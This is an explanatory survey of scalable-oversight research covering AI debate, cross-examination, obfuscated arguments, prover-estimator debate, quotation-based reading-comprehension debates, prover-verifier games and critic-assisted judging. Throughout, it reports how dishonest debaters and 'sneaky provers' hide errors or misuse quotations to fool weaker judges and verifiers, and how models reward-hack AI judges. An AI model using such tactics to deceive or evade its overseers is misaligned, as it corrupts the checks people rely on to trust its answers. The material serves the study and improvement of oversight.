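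### Questioning a copy of the debater

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The opponent can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it.

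The copy does not know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. In an example from *Writeup*, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the claim that there are five up to 10, and then that there are two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but the total of five then counts the number 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. When asked in advance, the debater says that "between" means greater than 5, and the judge can see that the last claim is false.

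In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If they usually say it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If they usually include the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows this to the judge. A debater who refuses to give a clear answer is harder to deal with. Barnes and colleagues hoped the judge would treat the refusal as evidence of evasion, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

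Developers can easily save a copy of an AI model but can't copy a person, so in the human debates the team asked the two sides to tell each other beforehand what they meant. If an answer in cross-examination still surprised the opponent, both went back to the original statement, fixed its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This works only if the debater assigned to lie acts in good faith. The team also designed a version with two people on each side, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question. They had not tested this version when *Writeup* appeared.

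The evidence that cross-examination works is a few promising practical examples and a mathematical result. In Irving and colleagues' original theory, a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any error.

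### Arguments too large to search

Real debaters can't do that, as Barnes found when she played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could reply with Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed and seemed to show that the pressure would be higher in one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this reply was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules of the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

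A judge who chose the point about perpetual motion because it was more convincing, as one might have, would be weighing two whole arguments against each other, which the rules were meant to avoid. The team thought judging one very small claim was more likely to work in subjects the judge does not understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that the problem was general. They define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know to be wrong, but whose few errors are hidden among so many steps that neither debater can find them. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who denies this picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of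 these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which could also factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

Barnes and Christiano admit that an honest debater could probably explain to the judge what is suspicious about this example. Their general recipe is more worrying. To defend a false statement F, a debater chooses another statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, since F is false. The debater then supports each claim with two more in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, of which one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

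The honest side cannot simply tell the judge to distrust long arguments, because true answers may need them too. Barnes and Christiano outlined honest arguments for their physics questions. With less than half of the argument filled in, each outline already had around 30 claims, and judges would often have needed at least 99% confidence about a single claim to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater says about an obfuscated one. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose steps look fine when checked, and a dispute about whether to trust it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

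The suggested cause is the difference between how experts know things and how they can prove them to others. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident because of long experience and a feel for which approaches work. Far less often can the expert write out an argument that justifies the same confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. If the overseer accepts only explicit argument, the expert must either leave that knowledge out or replace it with a long chain of steps that even the expert may be unable to search for errors. Some true answers therefore fail however clearly the expert writes.

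### Prover-estimator debate

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation. However, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the written argument can be impossibly long even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

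In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debate again concentrates on small parts of the argument, but the opponent has an easier job. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.

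In the next round, the prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the estimator's new probabilities imply a probability for the subclaim. If this differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference; if it differs in the other direction, the prover loses. In the last round, a human verdict on one small claim replaces the new estimates. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an estimator that misreports its probabilities early and reports them accurately later loses more than it gained.

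Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims for a false answer, one of them is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one, calls the estimate too low, and a human judges it immediately, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover doesn't benefit from hiding an error that neither side can find. If the answer and all ten subclaims were true and the prover knew it, the prover could call 90% too low and gain 0.1 every time.

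If the answer depends on all ten subclaims, though, a dishonest estimator can still insist that one of them is false and that nobody knows which. The estimator then gives the true answer a probability of 0%, which is off by 100 percentage points, but its estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10, so the honest prover still wins something, but not much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this weakness with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. Their example of a more stable argument is one for the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds do. If 800 of 1,200 studies are favourable, 200 of those 800, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. So ρ is 4, and it would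 still be 4 with 12,000 studies.

The main theorem has one part for each kind of error. For completeness, a prover that answers honestly can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost every question, where d is the number of levels of breakdown. For soundness, whatever the prover does, some estimator can hold its average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

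where η is a margin that more computation can shrink. A prover that is right half the time can therefore earn only about half as much as one that is always right. The difference becomes very small when an argument is fragile. With three levels, the honest payoff is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, and a smaller payoff means that training needs many more debates to detect it.

Completeness requires a stable argument in which the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. Soundness requires neither condition, so the protocol rejects false answers even when the prover's argument is unstable. It also rejects true answers that have only unstable arguments, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs, which can depend on every step, may need a separate method, such as computer checking. The theorem also assumes that human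 verdicts on the smallest claims are correct. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made the theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the idea to a wider audience. Barnes praised the mathematics in reply but said the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She read the protocol's original definition of stability as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the protocol loses its advantage over searching the whole argument when ρ is as large as the number of subclaims in each step. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For the ice cube, that might mean adding a kitchen experiment to the argument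 from Archimedes.

Irving added in the same discussion that the two AI systems must have similar abilities and knowledge. A much stronger prover could know where the flaw is and avoid it. Even if the two systems are equally matched, the theorem shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Developers cannot run the procedure in the proof, because it requires the true answers at every step, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

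*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) is the only experiment so far to train a prover and estimator from start to finish. It used small language models in both roles on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. The prover and estimator settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than the intended ones. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. But they started from a model with only about a billion parameters, which may have been too weak to break an argument down sensibly.

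## Debates in which the judge sees only quoted evidence

In the physics debates, a judge who doubted a claim could check it only against their own knowledge of physics. Most later debate experiments instead gave the judge quotations from a long story that only the debaters had read in full. A computer can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the story.

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers keep two answers to each question, the right one and a wrong one that earlier readers found tempting. Fiction is useful here because judges can't use general knowledge to work out what happened in an invented world. Before each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the judge how likely each answer was to be right, and in 91% of debates the judge gave a probability between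 45% and 55%.

### What a verified quotation proves

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, use a simple version of the check. A debater puts a quotation between tags, and a program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program then marks the quotation as verified or unverified for the judge. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations, but Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

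The mark shows only that the quoted words occur in the story in that order, not who speaks them, whether the speaker is lying, or what the next sentence says. Suppose a character says, "I never claimed the captain was dead." A debater could quote "the captain was dead" and the program would verify it. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also verify a question that a debater had turned into a statement. The judge also learns nothing about passages that nobody quotes. The only protection against these problems is an opponent who has read the story and quotes the missing context.

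Even a fair quotation can support both a right answer and a wrong one. In a story used in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), an alien ship is carrying off human passengers, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Both sides quoted the line "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition." The side defending the right answer read it literally, while the other side argued that masters who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters.

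The honest side replied, correctly, that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that something is absent. A second quotation was more useful: the machine says that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The judge still had to infer from that line that they were not bounty hunters, and the program could not check the inference.

### Extracts helped in 2022, but arguments did not

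In the earliest of these experiments, the judge could look at the story only briefly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

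The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, enough time to search the whole story but not to read it. For some questions they had only the story, for others they also had both sides' extracts, and for the rest they had the extracts and the arguments. The accuracy figures fall into three groups, according to which earlier readers were tempted by the wrong answer.

| Readers the wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
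|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Extracts raised accuracy in every group, but accuracy was a little lower when arguments accompanied the extracts than when workers saw the extracts alone. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. These 21 were as accurate as the 51 who said they had used the arguments.

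When judges saw arguments as well as extracts, each additional extract under an answer made them about four percentage points more likely to choose it. Some of that may reflect better evidence, but the number of extracts may also sway judges, even when all of them are genuine.

In this first experiment the writers worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. In the two-turn study, ten hired writers added counter-arguments with their own extracts. The time limit rose to five minutes per judgement, and only the better half of a pilot group of 32 judges stayed on. Judges could abstain, and the first scoring scheme made answering worthwhile if they were at least 60% sure. Under that scheme, judges who saw the story and extracts from both rounds were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of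 the time and wrong 20.7%. A stricter scheme, which made answering worthwhile only if judges were at least 75% sure, nearly removed the difference in wrong answers (13.7% without arguments, 13.3% with them). None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

### Skilled debaters, and a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues showed the judge none of the story except quotations, and they recruited stronger debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team, and participants served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. A consultant could write twice as much, so that the judge received as much text per round as in a debate. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for every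 extra round.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance. They also saw less of the story in debates, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters don't need to prove everything with quotations. The comparison calls for some caution because the team added the consultancies partway through the project and the mix of participants changed over the months.

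Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants came up equally often, consultancy's overall accuracy of 74% means that judges accepted about 88% of true answers, so most of their errors were accepting false ones. Debate errors can't be separated this way, because a judge who picks the wrong side both accepts a false answer (a failure of soundness) and rejects a true one (a failure of completeness).

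Michael and colleagues ran the same procedures with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so a second debater made no detectable difference. The model quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, so they rejected about a quarter of the true answers despite having verified quotations. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges can spot a consultant that lies badly but never fully trust an honest one.

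### Quotations with and without arguments

By early 2024 models could debate competently in this format. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the same model, to write 16 versions of each argument, and a program picked the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The team selected 21 human judges for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Each judge received 47 questions, and together they made 953 judgements.

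| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The figure for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. For comparison, an AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI advisers were. AI judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. These results are the best evidence from the period that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where the truth is in a text that both sides can quote.

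The most important result on restriction is in an appendix, where Khan and colleagues compared three formats for debates and consultancies, with GPT-4-Turbo as adviser and judge. Advisers could use quotations only, arguments only, or both, as was usual. Judges did worst with arguments only, since a dishonest adviser could make things up. They did best with quotations only, much better than with both. Any prose seems to have given the dishonest side a chance to explain the quotations away.

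A judge who sees only quotations, without the debaters' arguments, must supply the steps from evidence to conclusion. The AI judge did better without the arguments, which agrees with the 2022 results, in which people did at least as well with extracts alone. But these questions are mostly about motives and events, which a reader can often work out from a few lines. A layperson given quotations from a physics textbook could not have worked out what happens to the water when the ice cube melts without being able to apply the principle. Khan and colleagues did not try the quotations-only format on people, because a mixture of quotations and argument is more natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

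### When there is no text to quote

Hiding a story from a judge is an artificial way to make the judge ignorant. A future AI system may know more than its overseer because it reasons better, and then there may be no document to quote. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore used nine tasks, only three of which hid an article from the judge. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. All the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the Gemini Pro 1.5 debaters.

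Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants argue for a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues consider it a harder test to compare debate with the judge answering the question alone. When the judge couldn't see the article a question was about, debate helped it do better than it did alone, though not as well as it would have by reading the article. On the other tasks, debate gave little or no advantage. One possible reason is that the judge could already see everything relevant, so the debaters could add only reasoning, and the judge was no better at checking reasoning than at producing it. Kenton and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates.

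The researchers also let an AI adviser argue for whichever answer it believed, which is closer to how people use such systems. A lone adviser convinced the judge as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge followed the adviser less often, so it did slightly worse when the adviser was right (lower completeness) and much better when the adviser was wrong (higher soundness).

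These results came from the models of 2023 and 2024. The most recent large test with people is the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which again used no hidden text. It also tested judges who start with a view of their own, which Michael and colleagues had listed as untested. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. In a debate about aircraft, one side might argue that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the other that it only supported exploratory research.

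The study had 507 human participants in five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion. Roughly half held the wrong general view of their topic at first. Among individual judges who saw a debate on the statement they had to assess, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. There was no real change among those who had a consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the judges began below the 50% that guessing would give, and their final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, and in groups of this size the nine-point gap at the end could easily be luck. Debate moved judges towards the truth, but an overseer who is right 58% of the time cannot be relied on.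 When the researchers pooled judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed judges to start from a set of true or false beliefs, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the larger models were right far more often before any debate than people were after one, probably because they had learned the facts in training. They were weak judges only relative to the debater, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap was narrow. They also note that no subject experts checked their statements, and that the questions depended on specialised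 facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

Whether people or models judge better seems to depend on what the models already know. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates on contested factual claims. AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona. In the earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were much more accurate than models.

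### Why arguments seemed to start working

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers went from reporting that debate was unhelpful to reporting that it was promising, partly because they changed the question. Parrish and colleagues tested whether adding arguments to extracts helps people who can also search the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one. Khan and colleagues tested whether debate is better than consultancy or no help at all. Debate can pass the later tests even if it fails the first, and none of the later studies repeated the first test with people. The closest repeat is the quotations-only comparison with AI judges, in which arguments also failed to help.

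The experiments also differed in ways that might have made arguments more useful, and only some of these have been tested separately.

Researchers have tested the number of turns most, and it appears to matter least. A second round made no difference to the judges in 2022. Khan and colleagues got their best results with AI judges after one or two rounds rather than three or more. Kenton and colleagues, who used three rounds by default, found that the number made little difference. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. But nearly all of this evidence comes from AI judges. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side could reply to the other, so people may need the extra turn more than models do.

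Debater skill matters. In addition to their tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between weaker models, and these people were less accurate than those who judged GPT-4-Turbo's debates, although the questions were different. Bad writing is a less likely explanation for the failures of 2022, since two people who rated a sample of those arguments from 1 to 10 gave an average above 7.

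Judges who saw arguments in the first 2022 experiment typically finished in 57 seconds. Those in Khan and colleagues' study averaged at least nine minutes per judgement, based on a reported total of more than a thousand hours for at most 6,476 judgements. In 2022, changing the limit between 60 and 120 seconds had almost no effect on judges who saw arguments, and arguments still did not help when the limit was five minutes. Nobody has compared hurried and patient judges on the same debates across this full range of times.

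Access to the story changed as well, and it affects the result even if the arguments are equally good. Debaters can help a judge who cannot see the text, and is close to guessing, much more than one who can search it for 90 seconds and will be right about two times in three without help. Kenton and colleagues come closest to isolating this factor. Debate helped in their experiments mainly where an article was hidden from the judge, but those tasks also differed from the others in subject and difficulty. No study with human judges has varied access alone.

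### Evidence that judges never saw, and evidence they misread

A judge who depends on quotations may pick the wrong answer because the debaters never quoted the decisive line, or because the judge missed its meaning. Better debaters could fix the first problem. The second is closer to a failure of comprehension, and more quotations might even make it worse. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues read the debates that ended in wrong verdicts and recorded the causes, and a single verdict could have several.

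| Cause of a wrong verdict after debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence well | 46% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked or misread what the honest side presented | 38% | 25% |
| Debater failed to answer the other side | 21% | 26% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | not counted | 26% |

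The percentages in the first column are consistent with a total of about 24 wrong verdicts, and those in the second with about 57. Missing evidence was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in both studies. It was even more common in consultancy, where no opponent could supply what the consultant had hidden. There, judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of wrong verdicts in the first study and 74% in the second, and they overlooked something in 20% and 11%, respectively.

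These figures probably overstate how much better quotations would help. The researchers knew the right answer when they read the transcripts, and anyone who knows it can find a gap in almost any lost debate that some line from the story could have filled. Neither team reports showing the judge the missing line and asking for a new verdict, which would test this directly. The results of the quotations-only format also suggest that some AI judges were misled by what the dishonest side wrote about the evidence, rather than by missing evidence.

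Michael and colleagues separately counted wrong verdicts in which rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge. These made up 8% of wrong verdicts after debates, or about two cases. A ban on rhetorical devices would have prevented very few of the judges' mistakes, unless plain-looking sentences had the same effect on judges without the researchers noticing.

The last row of the table shows that judges who trust only what they can verify can reach a wrong verdict when the right answer is hard to demonstrate with quotations. This happened even though Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. An answer may depend on the tone of a whole chapter, or on the fact that something never happens, as with the bounty hunters who are not in the story. Going by the study's percentages, this difficulty contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all debates.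 The debaters in those cases could still argue for the right answer in their own words, which a rule admitting only verified quotations would have forbidden.

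## Training models to write for a weaker checker

In the debates about stories, researchers fixed the form of an adviser's message in advance. A developer can instead leave the form open and reward the model for correct answers that a weaker checker accepts, which pushes the model towards a style the checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind at OpenAI in 2024. They adapted a game that Anil and others had proposed in 2021 and tried only on toy problems.

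For comparison, they also trained a large model from the GPT-4 family without a checker, giving it arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren and rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right.

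To test whether people could assess such solutions, the team hired 75 raters and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The raters saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and made 15,983 judgements across all the models in the study. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model had written them before this training. They were slower and made more mistakes with solutions from the trained model, especially on questions that the model could not reliably solve.

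### A verifier and two provers

The remedy was to add a verifier, a much smaller model that scores each solution. The large model, called the prover, is instructed to play one of two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

In each round of training, the researchers first train a verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using an answer key and solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. Then they train the prover against that verifier. They restart both models for the next round and keep only the collected solutions, so each new verifier learns from wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly.

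For each problem the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for one of them minus the average score of the batch. The reward is

R = s × V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise,

where s is 1 if the answer suits the role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and −1 if it does not. Suppose the average score is 2.0 (the figures are invented). In the helpful role, a right solution that scores 2.6 earns 0.6, and a wrong one with the same score earns −0.6. A right solution that scores 1.9 earns −1. The prover therefore loses more by being right in a way the verifier doubts than by being wrong and fairly convincing.

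A reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under that reward the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which one had written a solution without checking the mathematics. Even with the reward above, a tiny model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by the end of the first round, though by the last round it could do no better than chance. Any rule about plain speech carries the same risk, because a checker that has learned to trust a style offers no protection against a liar who copies it.

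### The legibility tax

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the raters judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. This shortfall is the legibility tax. Unlike a failure of comprehension, it arises before the overseer reads anything, because the system finds the right answer less often.

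Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the tax may be too high, because the same text served as both the model's working and its explanation. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read. The human test left out every problem for which a model produced only right or only wrong solutions, about a third of the problems in each round, so it doesn't show how people judge answers to problems that the model always gets wrong.

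The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In one early solution, it adds 45 and 90 minutes and gets 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later one, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. Every other step is sound. But progress was uneven, and another solution from the same round uses 11 as the number of days in November.

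The abstract reports that people also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, but the evidence for this is poor. It comes from a pilot in which ten raters had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy may have fallen because they got tired, and it might have fallen further if they hadn't been improving with practice. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix and mark the graph as coming from a "potentially flawed" campaign.

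The size of the verifier also mattered. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's. Results were similar with verifiers up to about a sixtieth, but training became unstable with a verifier at a ten-thousandth. When asked for a man's age, which was 45, one prover repeatedly promised to define some useful concepts and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". Training also failed with a verifier as large as the prover. The prover answered well but illegibly, and later verifiers were no harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of such a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues say that badly tuned settings could explain both failures.

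We can't learn from experiments on school mathematics whether a person checking a far more capable system would be like the verifier that was too small, but they might be. The method also requires known answers for training. Where nobody knows the answers, a developer would have to hope that a model trained to be legible on easier questions stays legible on hard ones, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

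### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second could turn the result into an explanation. This was partly for safety, since training pressure on the first model's working might teach it to hide its intentions there, and using a separate explainer avoids that pressure.

In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried the idea. They trained a solver for correctness and then stopped changing it. A translator rewrote each solution for a small verifier. Its reward required it to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which also received the correct answer, wrote a convincing case for a wrong one.

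| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This is unsurprising, because the translator was not allowed to change the answer. Kim and Lee did not run a human experiment, so whether people can check the translations still needs testing. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. The comparison with the single prover may also be unfair, because that model had no chance to work out the problem before writing its solution. Kim and Lee accept that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

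The solver was wrong 43% of the time. If the translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, it has to make those wrong answers look right. In Kim and Lee's proof, both translators try to trick the verifier in such cases. For the experiment, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that the translator lost points for making a wrong solution more convincing than average. At the settings they chose, however, it lost even more for making one less convincing than average, so the reward did little to encourage exposing the error.

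A translation is faithful, in their sense, if it ends with the same answer as the solver, even if its steps have nothing to do with how the solver got there. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, since a reader can check the proof without knowing where it came from. It matters more if an overseer wants to know why a system recommends something. A translator also can't do much for the expert in the physics debates who is justifiably confident but has no short argument to offer.

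### A critic that takes a stance

Unlike the games described so far, debate needs only a judge, not an answer key. Developers could in principle use it to train models on questions whose answers nobody knows, if the judge's verdicts are accurate enough.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, examines how accurate these verdicts are, without training any models on them. A strong model proposes an answer, a critic decides whether it agrees and argues for that stance, and a weaker judge then gives a verdict. In the full version, the proposer and the critic each speak twice. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, and the judge saw every task in full.

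The comparison was a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings of debater and judge, although one of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic made no difference for the other two pairings.

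Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening speech, and later speeches hardly changed the verdicts. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not help judges as much as the critic did.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it read. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancies, but in only 16–31% of those from debates. It summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. The researchers treat this explanation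 as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also trained no model on these judges' verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit them.

### A critic with a word limit

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports what happens when training does use the judge's verdicts. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means that a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

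One Gemini model served as both the generator, which solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic. The critic could send the judge one written critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge, a smaller Gemini model that did not change during training, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

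| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

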